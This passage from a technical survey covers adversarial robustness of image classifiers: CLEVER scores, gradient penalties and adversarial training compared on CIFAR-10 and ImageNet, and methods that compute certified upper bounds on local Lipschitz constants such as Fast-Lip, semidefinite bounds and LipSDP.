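Weng and colleagues also claimed that the score ranks networks by robustness in the same order as attacks do. Their averages support this only in part. With a random rival, the attack ranks the ImageNet networks, from most to least robust, as ResNet-50, MobileNet and Inception-v3, while CLEVER gives the reverse order. However, the attack's three averages differ by less than 10% and are only upper bounds. On MNIST, bounded ReLU raised the score against all rivals from 0.721 to 0.833, while the perturbation the attack needed fell from 1.500 to 1.337. On CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU lowered both measures. Distillation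 raised both measures on both datasets.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when they match and 0 when they are unrelated. Between CLEVER scores and Carlini–Wagner perturbations against all rivals in the 2-norm, it is 0.4 for the four MNIST networks and 0.8 for the four CIFAR-10 networks, but four networks are too few to establish how well the rankings agree. *GREAT Score* (2023) reports a rank correlation of 0.8 on ImageNet between a different robustness score and RobustBench, a ranking based on strong attacks.

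The score may be more useful for comparisons within a single network. For one photograph of a bustard, ResNet-50's scores against three other classes were 0.13, 0.61 and 0.64, and the attack needed perturbations of size 0.16, 0.82 and 0.85. An error that affects all three estimates alike does not change their order. Comparing a defended network with an undefended one is riskier, because gradients may be masked only in the defended network.

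### Sampled Lipschitz constants in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still cites CLEVER, sometimes without distinguishing an estimate from a bound. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) lists it among methods that aim to compute tighter upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant. The 2026 review by Luo and colleagues has a section explaining the extreme value argument, but the section does not mention Goodfellow's objection.

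Control engineers also use the method, often for physical systems they can only observe. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes fitting a reverse Weibull distribution to the largest slopes between pairs of recorded transitions and taking its location parameter as the Lipschitz constant. This is Wood and Zhang's version, which failed on image classifiers. It is better suited to systems with only a few state variables, because random pairs line up with the gradient more often in low dimensions. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) also uses Wood and Zhang's method, which converges to the true constant only in the limit of unlimited data. The paper therefore adds a confidence margin for finite samples, using a step adapted partly from Weng and colleagues.

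*Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* (2026) is more cautious and describes most methods of estimating a Lipschitz constant from data as heuristic, including its own. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains that a Lipschitz constant is a maximum over all inputs, so no one can estimate an upper bound for it without sampling every input. A sample does support a lower confidence bound, a number that lies below the true constant with a chosen probability. Lowering that probability raises the number and makes it more likely to exceed the constant, which is as close to an upper bound as this approach comes. A robustness certificate needs an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, so a lower bound is not enough.

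Better sampling can reduce the error. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (2025) draws points non-uniformly and finds a clear advantage when gradients vanish in some parts of the input space and vary strongly in others, which is common in deeper and wider networks. The paper names scalability as the main limitation of its method and of all other known ways of verifying neural networks.

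## Training networks to have small input gradients

CLEVER estimates the gradients of a trained network, whereas a gradient penalty changes training by adding the size of the input gradient at each training image to the loss. If the margin stays the same, halving the gradient doubles the first-order radius. However, the penalty applies only at the image, and the decision boundary moves farther away only if the gradient also stays small between the image and the boundary.

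### One-step attacks and the penalty

Most penalties use the gradient of the loss, not of the margin. Let ℓ(x) be the loss at x. For a small perturbation δ, ℓ(x + δ) is approximately ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ(x)·δ. When δ has size at most ε, the second term can reach ε times the dual norm of the gradient, so the worst loss in a small ball is

max ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖∗.

Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side, using an attack to choose δ, while a gradient penalty minimises the right-hand side. If the attack takes a single gradient step, the two agree to first order. For the infinity-norm, the attack is the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) and the penalty is the 1-norm of the loss gradient. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) prove in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that an early form of adversarial training, which averages the losses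 on the clean and attacked images, amounts to a penalty of weight ε/2.

The approximation can be poor even for a linear classifier, because the loss is curved. In the two-pixel example, an attack of 2-norm 0.05 raises the logistic loss by 0.0019, and the formula predicts 0.0017. An attack of 2-norm 0.5 raises it by 0.072, but the formula predicts only 0.017.

Drucker and LeCun proposed penalizing the size of the input gradient in 1991, under the name double backpropagation, to improve accuracy on new data. The first backward pass computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the second differentiates the size of that gradient with respect to the weights. From 2015 on, several groups, including Lyu and colleagues and Ross and Doshi-Velez, used the penalty as a defence against adversarial attacks.

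Hein and Andriushchenko derived a different penalty from their certificate. This cross-Lipschitz penalty averages the squared gradient differences over all pairs of the m classes:

(1/m²) Σₖ Σₕ ‖∇fₕ(x) − ∇fₖ(x)‖₂²,

where fₖ is the score of class k. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues rewrite the squared 2-norm of the loss gradient in a similar form, with c as the correct class and qₖ as the probability the network assigns to class k:

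Σₖ Σₕ qₖqₕ (∇f_c(x) − ∇fₖ(x))·(∇f_c(x) − ∇fₕ(x)).

Every difference in the loss gradient involves the correct class, and classes with negligible probability contribute little. The cross-Lipschitz penalty weights all pairs of classes equally, so with ten classes, 80% of its terms concern boundaries between two wrong classes. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, strong cross-Lipschitz penalties lowered accuracy much more than loss-gradient penalties did for the same reduction in vulnerability, even though a network can shrink its loss gradient just by becoming more confident.

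### Gradients and the number of pixels

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also studied how large gradients are before training. Standard initialization gives the weights of a linear unit connected to all d pixels a variance of order 1/d, which keeps the variance of the unit's output independent of d. Each weight then has a typical size of 1/√d, so the absolute values of all d weights add up to about √d. Changing every pixel by ε can therefore change the output by about ε√d. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier predicted growth in proportion to d because they did not account for the weights shrinking as d increases.

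The theorem for deep ReLU networks makes five assumptions:

- Each unit is on with probability one half, independently of the weights.
- The units form layers, and no path through the network crosses a layer twice.
- Each weight has mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to its unit.
- Weights in different layers are independent.
- Two weights of the same unit are uncorrelated.

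The derivative of a score with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from the pixel to the score. Each path whose units are all on contributes the product of its weights. Squaring this sum and averaging over the random weights cancels the products of different paths. This leaves, for each path, a product with one factor of (2/n) · ½ = 1/n per unit.

We can add up these products by considering a random walk that starts at the score and moves backwards, choosing each of a unit's n inputs with equal probability. The product for a path is the probability that the walk follows it. Every walk ends at a pixel, and in a fully connected network all d pixels are equally likely, so the products for one pixel sum to 1/d. A typical derivative therefore has size 1/√d, regardless of the network's depth and layer widths. The same holds for convolutional networks, apart from small effects at the image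 borders.

The score gradient thus has a 2-norm of about 1 and a 1-norm of order √d, so the same change per pixel has about 14 times the effect on an ImageNet network as on an MNIST network. The effect grows with d because a perturbation with a fixed change per pixel has a 2-norm that grows like √d. Under a fixed 2-norm limit, the effect would not grow.

Average pooling replaces a block of n neighbouring values with their mean, so its weights are all 1/n, whereas the theory assumes random weights of size 1/√n. For a network that shrinks its images only by average pooling, the theory predicts gradients that do not depend on d. After training on CIFAR-10, networks with average pooling were more robust than others of similar accuracy, but their gradients were about ten times larger than predicted.

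The theorem covers only random weights. Training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues support their claim about trained networks with experiments. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a similar convolutional network at each size. The average 1-norm of the loss gradient on test images still grew like √d, and so did the vulnerability, the share of images whose classification an attack of a given size can change. Accuracy did not depend on image size. Adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes several gradient steps and returns to the permitted ball after each, reduced this growth and removed it at high strength.

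These results support only limited conclusions about trained networks. Copying pixels adds no information, and a network that first averaged the copies would have the same gradient 1-norm at every image size, so the task does not force the norm to grow. Networks trained with PGD came close to this, with nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at all four sizes. In a second experiment, on real photographs from 12 merged ImageNet classes, vulnerability again grew with resolution, but PGD training achieved a better trade-off on the large images than on reduced ones. The theorem also does not cover residual networks. The attacks in these experiments changed each pixel by at most 0.08% of its range, or 0.2/255, about a fortieth of the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

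*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) instead keeps the image size fixed and varies the dimension of the subspace that confines the perturbation. This separates the number of pixels from the number of directions an attacker can use.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the first-order formula at a larger perturbation size, 0.5% of the pixel range (about 1.3/255). They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 using 1-norm and 2-norm gradient penalties, one-step attacks and PGD. The average gradient norm almost determined a network's vulnerability, regardless of the training method. This supports using the penalty for small perturbations and for averages over many images, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a single image.

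Their measurements on the enlarged images also show a problem with any gradient penalty applied at the training images. After about 50 epochs, even without a penalty, gradient norms on the training images kept falling and no longer depended on image size, while those on test images rose and still scaled like √d. Training past the point of lowest test loss improved accuracy slightly but made the networks considerably more vulnerable.

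### A lower bound with an error term

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, give a condition under which a small gradient at x does guarantee robustness. Let g be the smallest margin of the correct class over any rival, and let ω(ε) be the most by which g can fall below its linear prediction within distance ε of any input. Then no perturbation smaller than ε changes the prediction if

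g(x) − ε‖∇g(x)‖∗ − ω(ε) ≥ 0.

A robust network therefore needs a large margin, a small gradient and a small linearization error ω(ε). For a smooth network, ω(ε) is at most ½Kε², which gives the curvature certificate. The condition also applies to ReLU networks, which have no finite K. In practice, ω(ε) is computable only for the simplest networks, so Finlay and Oberman estimate it with CLEVER's sampling method and call the result heuristic.

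Their penalty is the squared gradient norm, which corresponds to a different attacker. This attacker can choose a perturbation of any size s, but s²/(2λ) is subtracted from the resulting increase in loss. To first order, the attacker's net gain is s‖∇ℓ‖∗ − s²/(2λ), which is largest at s = λ‖∇ℓ‖∗, where it equals (λ/2)‖∇ℓ‖∗².

To avoid double backpropagation, they replace the squared 2-norm with a finite difference,

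((ℓ(x + hu) − ℓ(x))/h)²,

where u is the gradient direction scaled to length one and h is 0.01. One backward pass finds u. A second, ordinary pass differentiates the expression with respect to the weights while holding u fixed. On CIFAR-10 networks this was about 50% faster than double backpropagation. The finite difference also includes part of the linearization error, so minimising it discourages bending over the distance h.

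The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10, with perturbations measured in the infinity-norm. The penalty for these networks is the squared 1-norm of the input gradient, with weight λ. The attack columns give the error under the best of four attacks on 1,000 images, and the bound columns give the estimated upper limit on the error.

| Training | Clean | Attacks, 2/255 | Bound, 2/255 | Attacks, 8/255 | Bound, 8/255 | Hours |
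|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.36% | 70.82% | 100% | 98.94% | 100% | 2.1 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.45% | 24.92% | 19.40% | 70.41% | 100% | 5.2 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 9.02% | 18.47% | 20.66% | 58.69% | 55.30% | 5.2 |
| PGD attacks of 2/255 | 6.17% | 16.80% | 16.02% | 53.90% | 100% | 10.8 |
| PGD attacks of 8/255 | 16.33% | 22.86% | 26.59% | 46.02% | 58.32% | 12.1 |

Three of the six bounds below 100% are lower than the error under attack on the same images. A valid bound cannot be, so the estimate of ω(ε) is too small to rely on. Finlay and Oberman acknowledge that the bound fails on some images. They describe the penalty as competitive with adversarial training, but the network trained on attacks of 2/255 has a lower error than both penalised networks in every column that reports a measured error. The penalty's advantage is that training takes half as long.

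Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the squared 2-norm penalty took about 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for ordinary training. An image counted as an error if the correct class was not among the five most likely. With λ = 1, the clean error rose from 6.94% to 10.26%, and the error under attacks of 2/255 fell from 90.21% to 52.79%. Under attacks of 8/255, the error was still 95.93%. In the 2-norm, the average perturbation needed for a successful attack rose from 0.55 to 1.75. Multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet would have taken too much computation, so there was no direct comparison with it.

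### Bending around the training image

A loss of 50t² has zero gradient at t = 0, so a gradient penalty there is zero too, but the loss reaches 2 at t = 0.2. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured this kind of bending as the largest linearization error in a ball:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − ∇ℓ(x)·δ|.

For CIFAR-10 networks trained on PGD attacks of one or two steps, γ at 8/255 was on the order of 10, which is large compared with the loss of 2.3 for a network that assigns equal probability to all ten classes. With four or more steps, γ fell to about 0.1. Training on weak attacks can therefore produce a network whose loss is low where those attacks end but high elsewhere in the ball, which is a form of gradient masking.

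Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found a related change after fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy at 4/255 was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD; afterwards, it was 61.0% and 56.9%. FGSM had become nearly as effective as PGD because the loss was now close to linear around each image.

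They use a quadratic approximation of the loss to explain why low curvature helps. The approximation gives a lower bound on the smallest successful perturbation. This bound has the same form as the curvature certificate, but uses the loss gradient instead of the margin gradient and the largest Hessian eigenvalue at x instead of K. Because the Hessian is evaluated only at x, the bound applies to the approximation and not to the network. They also give an upper bound, which equals the lower bound when the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. The average absolute cosine between these two directions was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

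This alignment suggests penalising curvature along the gradient only. Their method, CURE, minimises

ℓ(x) + c‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where z is the vector of the gradient's signs, scaled to length one. CURE penalises changes in the gradient but not its size. It needs two backward passes per step, against about ten for a strong attack. On CIFAR-10, 20 epochs of fine-tuning with CURE raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 0.0% to 36.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 81.2%. Adversarial training gave 43.7% and 79.4%. For a wider residual network, CURE reached 41.4% under attack and adversarial training 45.8%. More PGD steps lowered the 41.4% only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack was less successful, so masking is an unlikely explanation for the gain.

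Qin and colleagues penalise the linearization error directly. By the triangle inequality,

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |∇ℓ(x)·δ| + γ(ε, x)

for every δ in the ball. Their local linearity regularizer, LLR, searches for the perturbation δ′ with the largest linearization error and minimises

ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|∇ℓ(x)·δ′|.

The search resembles an attack but needs fewer gradient steps. If we knew γ exactly, the inequality would certify that the correct class keeps a probability above one half whenever ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖∗ + γ is below log 2. But a gradient search can miss the worst perturbation, so it gives only a lower bound on γ.

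The next table compares accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. All four networks have the same architecture and use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy against robustness. The strong attack targets each incorrect class in turn.

| Training | Clean | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 57.94% | 49.79% |
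| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 50.53% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 45.51% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 52.81% |

LLR is less accurate than adversarial training under the weak attack but more accurate under the strong one. Moving to the stronger attack lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 8 points and the LLR network's by less than 4. On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues reported 47% accuracy under attacks of size 4/255, the best result at the time, and LLR trained five times faster than adversarial training.

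*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) adds a similar linearity penalty to adversarial training to prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which a network stays robust to the attack used in training but suddenly loses its robustness to stronger ones.

### Natural gradients and smooth activations

For years the plain gradient penalty looked inferior to adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, obtained much better results by applying it to a modern architecture. They trained a Swin Transformer, a vision network with smooth activation functions, on ImageNet with the objective

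0.8 ℓ(x) + 1.2 (ε/σ) ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁.

Here ε is 4/255, and σ = 0.225 converts it to the scale of the normalised images. The penalty uses only natural (unperturbed) images. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes one that doesn't use gradients, then tested the networks at three sizes.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
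| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| PGD, three steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalty achieves 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255, in 63% of the computing time. The gap grows from under half a point at 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255, as expected of a first-order method. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues caution that adversarial training at a smaller radius might have done better at 1/255 and 2/255. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 brought accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

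Several checks suggest that the robustness is real. Doubling the attack steps raised AutoAttack's success rate by only 0.02 percentage points. The penalised network kept 63.59% accuracy against perturbations made for the adversarially trained network, but only 54% against PGD on its own gradients. If its gradients were masked, one would expect the transferred perturbations to lower accuracy more than PGD did.

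The result depends heavily on smooth activations. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLU units in a pretrained ResNet-50 with GeLU or SiLU, which are smooth, and trained each version with both methods. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94%, 6.82% | 59.46%, 31.60% |
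| GeLU | 60.34%, 30.00% | 59.34%, 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84%, 30.58% | 60.58%, 33.40% |

Smooth units improve adversarial training by one or two points but the penalty by about 23. The likely cause is the second backward pass. Each ReLU unit contributes a factor of 0 or 1 to the input gradient, and the derivative of this factor is zero almost everywhere. The weight updates therefore don't account for units that switch on or off as the weights change. Finlay and Oberman's finite difference compares the loss at two separate points, so it can include the effect of units that switch between them, which may be one reason their penalty worked on ReLU networks. Smoothness also helps adversarial training in another way. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent robustness on test images from falling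 late in training.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also needed an adaptive optimiser and a small initial learning rate, because the gradient norm changes drastically early in training. Without these settings, performance collapsed even for smooth networks, which may explain some earlier failures.

In their measurements, the gradient at the image also explains little of the remaining gap. The penalised and the adversarially trained Swin networks both had an average loss gradient of 2-norm 0.31 at test images, and their average Hessian norms were 0.79 and 0.75. An ordinary network had a gradient norm of 28.7 and a Hessian norm of about a million. Moving away from the image in the direction of an attack, the gradient and curvature rise faster for the penalised network than for the adversarially trained one. Briefly fine-tuning the adversarially trained network with the penalty applied at attacked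 images instead of natural ones raised its accuracy under AutoAttack to 56.49%.

Properties of the gradient other than its size also affect robustness. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align the gradient of a class score with the edges in the image, without penalizing the gradient's norm. The network reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack and 76.80% on clean images.

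FGSM training and the gradient penalty have the same objective to first order, but they can produce different results. At a perturbation size of 4/255, a Swin network trained with FGSM suffered catastrophic overfitting. At epoch 57, its accuracy was 52% under FGSM but 9.78% under 100 steps of PGD. Training with the gradient penalty did not cause this collapse.

### Adversarial training in 2025 and 2026

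Multi-step adversarial training remains the standard method. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses ImageNet classifiers trained with three-step PGD and evaluates them with AutoAttack at 4/255, the same procedure as in the 2024 comparison. It also includes 17 classifiers from the top of the February 2025 RobustBench ranking. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) also builds on adversarial training and describes some loss of clean accuracy as a common side effect.

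Researchers continue to study one-step attacks as a way to train with less compute. *SORA* (2026) adds second-order information to these attacks and reports 57.26% clean accuracy and 18.56% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. These results cannot be compared directly with those of the gradient penalty, because the perturbations are twice as large as in the 2024 experiments and the dataset is different.

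On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' gradient penalty reached 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and 77.74% on clean images. Three-step adversarial training reached 42.05% under AutoAttack and 69.81% on clean images. The penalty is therefore a serious option when computing time or clean accuracy matters more than a few points of robust accuracy.

Adversarial training doesn't yield a certificate, and neither do these penalties, except for the curvature penalty of Entesari and colleagues, which lowers a proven bound that holds at every input. The other methods lower gradients, curvature or linearization errors at or near the training images, but a certificate for a new image needs a proven bound over a whole ball around it. When Finlay and Oberman used an estimated global Lipschitz constant to bound the error of their CIFAR-10 networks in the infinity-norm,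 the bound was 100% at every radius.

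## Computing an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant

Certifying a trained network requires a proven upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant L(R), which sampling cannot provide. The methods in this section replace the network with a simpler model whose possible gradients include every gradient the network can produce in the ball, and usually others. The largest gradient of the simpler model is therefore an upper bound on L(R).

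### The product of layer norms

By the chain rule, the gradient of g is a product of weight matrices and diagonal matrices whose entries are 1 for units that are on and 0 for units that are off. The diagonal matrices cannot lengthen a vector. A weight matrix W lengthens it by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖, which is its largest singular value. Let w be the predicted class's row of the last weight matrix minus the rival's row. The 2-norm of the gradient is then at most

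‖w‖ ⋯ ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖.

This bound holds at every input, so after computing it once, we can certify any image with a single run of the network. Software usually estimates spectral norms by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below, so a certificate has to allow for the remaining error. Luo and colleagues note that power iteration converges slowly when the two largest singular values are close together.

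The product can be far too large even for two layers. Take the margin

g(x) = 5 − relu(10x₁) − 10 relu(x₂).

The first layer multiplies the first pixel by 10 and the second by 1, so its norm is 10. The second layer has weights −1 and −10, so its norm is √101, or about 10.05. The product of the norms is 100.5, but the steepest gradient the network can produce is (−10, −10), with a 2-norm of 14.1. The product is too large because it combines the worst case for each layer, and these occur in different directions. The first layer stretches the first pixel most, but the unit that receives this pixel has a weight of only −1 in the second layer. At x = (0.1, 0.1), the margin is 3. The exact constant certifies a radius of 0.212, which is the true distance to the boundary, while the product certifies only 0.030.

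The product also changes when we rescale a unit's incoming and outgoing weights by reciprocal factors, although g stays the same. In the example, we can rescale both units so that these weights all have size √10. The layer norms are then √10 and √20, and their product is √200 ≈ 14.1, the exact Lipschitz constant.

The misalignment gets worse with depth. Virmaux and Scaman studied it in 2018 for layers whose worst directions are random and independent. In that case, according to Luo and colleagues, the product overstates the constant by a factor of about π for each layer of activations, or about 30,000 for nine such layers. The directions in trained networks are not independent, so this factor is only a guide. Virmaux and Scaman's method, SeqLip, corrects the product for the alignment between neighbouring layers. In practice it uses a greedy search that can underestimate the constant, so its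 result is not a guaranteed upper bound.

### Fast-Lip

Fast-Lip uses the fact that many units cannot change state within a small ball. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a guaranteed alternative to CLEVER's sampling. The method has four steps.

1. Bound the pre-activation of every unit over the ball.
2. Use these bounds to sort the units into always on, always off and undecided.
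3. Bound each entry of the gradient over all combinations of states for the undecided units.
4. Take the dual norm of the vector of largest absolute entries.

An example with two pixels and three units shows all four steps. Let

g(x) = 0.9 − relu(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − 4 relu(x₁ + x₂ − 2) − relu(2x₁ − x₂ − 0.4),

and take the infinity-norm ball of radius 0.1 around x = (0.5, 0.5), where g is 0.3. Each pre-activation is linear in the pixels, so it can change by at most 0.1 times the 1-norm of its weights.

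| Unit | Pre-activation at x | Range over the ball | State | Contribution to the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | always on | (−1, −1) |
| Second | −1 | −1.2 to −0.8 | always off | (0, 0) |
| Third | 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.4 | undecided | (−2, 1) or (0, 0) |

The first gradient entry lies between −3 and −1, and the second between −1 and 0, so their largest absolute values are 3 and 1. The dual norm is the 1-norm, so the bound is 3 + 1 = 4 and the certified radius is 0.3/4 = 0.075.

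The true maximum is 3. The gradient is (−3, 0) when the third unit is on and (−1, −1) when it is off. Fast-Lip combines the first entry from the on state with the second entry from the off state, which no single input can produce. The exact constant would certify 0.1, which here is the true distance. Global bounds certify much smaller distances because they must include the effect of the steep second unit. The exact global constant is 11, which certifies 0.027. The product of the layers' infinity-norm bounds is 3 × 6 = 18, which certifies 0.017.

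In deeper networks, the pre-activations are no longer linear in the pixels. Weng and colleagues therefore enclose each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines. If its pre-activation z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, then

(u/(u − l)) z ≤ relu(z) ≤ (u/(u − l)) (z − l).

The sign of each weight into the next layer determines whether the upper or lower line applies. This produces two linear functions of the pixels that bound the next pre-activation from above and below, and the formula for linear classifiers gives their extremes over the ball. Repeating this for each layer gives the ranges for the whole network.

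Fast-Lip bounds the gradient by working backwards from the output, computing an interval for the derivative of g with respect to each unit's output. If a unit is always on, its interval is passed back unchanged. If it is always off, zero is passed back, and if it is undecided, the interval is extended to include zero. Fast-Lip then multiplies these intervals by the weights and adds up the lower and upper ends separately to get the intervals for the preceding layer. This takes less computation than starting from the pixels, because there are far fewer classes than pixels.

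The same pair of linear functions can bound the output itself, without a Lipschitz constant. If the lower bound on g is positive over the whole ball, the prediction cannot change. Weng and colleagues call this method Fast-Lin. The next table gives average certified radii in the 2-norm for 100 test images with random rival classes, and the average size of the perturbation an attack needed. The layers have 1,024 or 2,048 units.

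| Network | Product of norms | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.402 | 0.590 | 0.633 | 1.878 |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 0.102 | 0.270 | 0.439 | 2.039 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.177 | 0.065 | 0.189 | 1.892 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.0033 | 0.0142 | 0.0765 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 0.0108 | 0.0033 | 0.0413 | 0.764 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 0.0003 | 0.0041 | 0.0594 | 0.973 |

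Fast-Lip took between 0.2 and 96 seconds per image on one processor core. Its certificates shrink much faster with depth than Fast-Lin's, and for two of the six networks even the product of layer norms gives larger certificates. A small example shows how the product can give a tighter bound than Fast-Lip. For the margin 1 + relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂), the possible gradients are (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 0), so the exact constant in the 2-norm is 2. The product of the layer norms is also √2 × √2 = 2. If each ReLU may be active or inactive, Fast-Lip bounds the sizes of the two gradient entries separately, by 2 and 1, and combines them into √5, or about 2.24.

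In the infinity-norm, Fast-Lip certifies much larger radii than the product bound, but smaller ones than Fast-Lin. On the three-layer MNIST network, the average certified radius was 0.0124 for Fast-Lip, 0.00007 for the product and 0.0222 for Fast-Lin. In the 1-norm, Fast-Lip beat Fast-Lin on the two-layer network, with 5.10 against 3.88. The dual norm in this case is the largest absolute gradient entry, so the last step cannot combine entries from incompatible activation states.

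### Semidefinite bounds

Fast-Lip bounds each entry of the gradient separately, while semidefinite methods bound the entries together by optimising over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. These problems are convex, so a solver can find the global optimum.

Raghunathan and colleagues derived a bound of this type for networks with one hidden layer and perturbations measured in the infinity-norm. Let W be the first weight matrix and v the vector of output weights. The gradient is Wᵀdiag(v)s, where s is the vector of the units' slopes. Its 1-norm equals the largest value of t·Wᵀdiag(v)s over all vectors t with entries between −1 and 1. The derivation then relaxes the problem twice.

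First, it lets s be any vector with entries between 0 and 1, whether or not some input produces it. The problem then no longer depends on x, so the bound is global. The problem is still hard because it resembles the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

The second relaxation makes the problem convex. Raghunathan and colleagues rescale s to run from −1 to 1, then stack the number 1, t and s into one vector y. The objective is then linear in the matrix yyᵀ, which has rank one, no negative eigenvalues and diagonal entries of at most 1. They drop the rank condition and keep the other two.

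For the three-unit network above, the semidefinite bound equals the true global constant, 11, so neither relaxation loosens the bound beyond the effect of ignoring the location of x. For the margin 1 + relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂), the exact constant in the infinity-norm is 2. The semidefinite bound is 1 + √2, or about 2.41, and Fast-Lip gives 3 when both units are undecided. Multiplying the spectral norms and converting to the infinity-norm with a factor of √d gives 2.83.

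The problem also has a dual, in which every choice of the dual variables gives a valid upper bound. A solver can therefore stop early without losing the guarantee. Raghunathan and colleagues used this property to train the weights and the dual variables together. Their MNIST network had 4.2% error on clean images and a certificate that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the error above 35%.

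LipSDP handles networks of any depth in the 2-norm. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, compare two arbitrary inputs instead of examining the gradient at one. Let Δx be the difference between the inputs and Δg the difference between their margins. For hidden unit i, let Δzᵢ be the difference in its pre-activation and Δaᵢ the difference in its output. A ReLU's output changes in the same direction as its pre-activation and by no more, so

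Δaᵢ (Δzᵢ − Δaᵢ) ≥ 0.

The method looks for a number L and multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 such that

L²‖Δx‖² − (Δg)² ≥ Σᵢ λᵢ Δaᵢ (Δzᵢ − Δaᵢ)

for all values of Δx and all the Δaᵢ, including combinations that the network cannot produce. For the real network the right-hand side is never negative, so |Δg| is at most L‖Δx‖. Both sides are quadratic, so the condition requires that a certain matrix have no negative eigenvalues. LipSDP minimises L² subject to this requirement. The same argument works for tanh and other activation functions whose slopes have known limits.

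LipSDP thus replaces each ReLU with any response whose slope lies between 0 and 1. The biases cancel when we take differences, so the method does not use the positions of the kinks, and the bound is again global.

Using fewer multipliers makes the problem smaller but the bound looser. In this section's first example, where the product of norms was 100.5, one multiplier for the whole hidden layer gives a bound of 55.5, and one multiplier per unit gives 14.1, the exact constant. For networks with one hidden layer, the bound from separate multipliers is never larger than the smallest product of norms that rescaling the units can give.

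### The exact constant

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, by Jordan and Dimakis, gives a method called LipMIP that finds L(R) itself. Before maximising the gradient norm, it has to settle what the gradient is at a kink. Software assigns a ReLU some fixed slope at zero, usually 0, and this choice can produce a gradient that belongs to no nearby input. Jordan and Dimakis give the example

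2x − relu(x) + relu(−x),

which equals x everywhere. With a slope of 0 at the kink, back-propagation returns 2 at x = 0, although the true slope is 1. Maximising over all the gradients that the software returns would double the Lipschitz constant.

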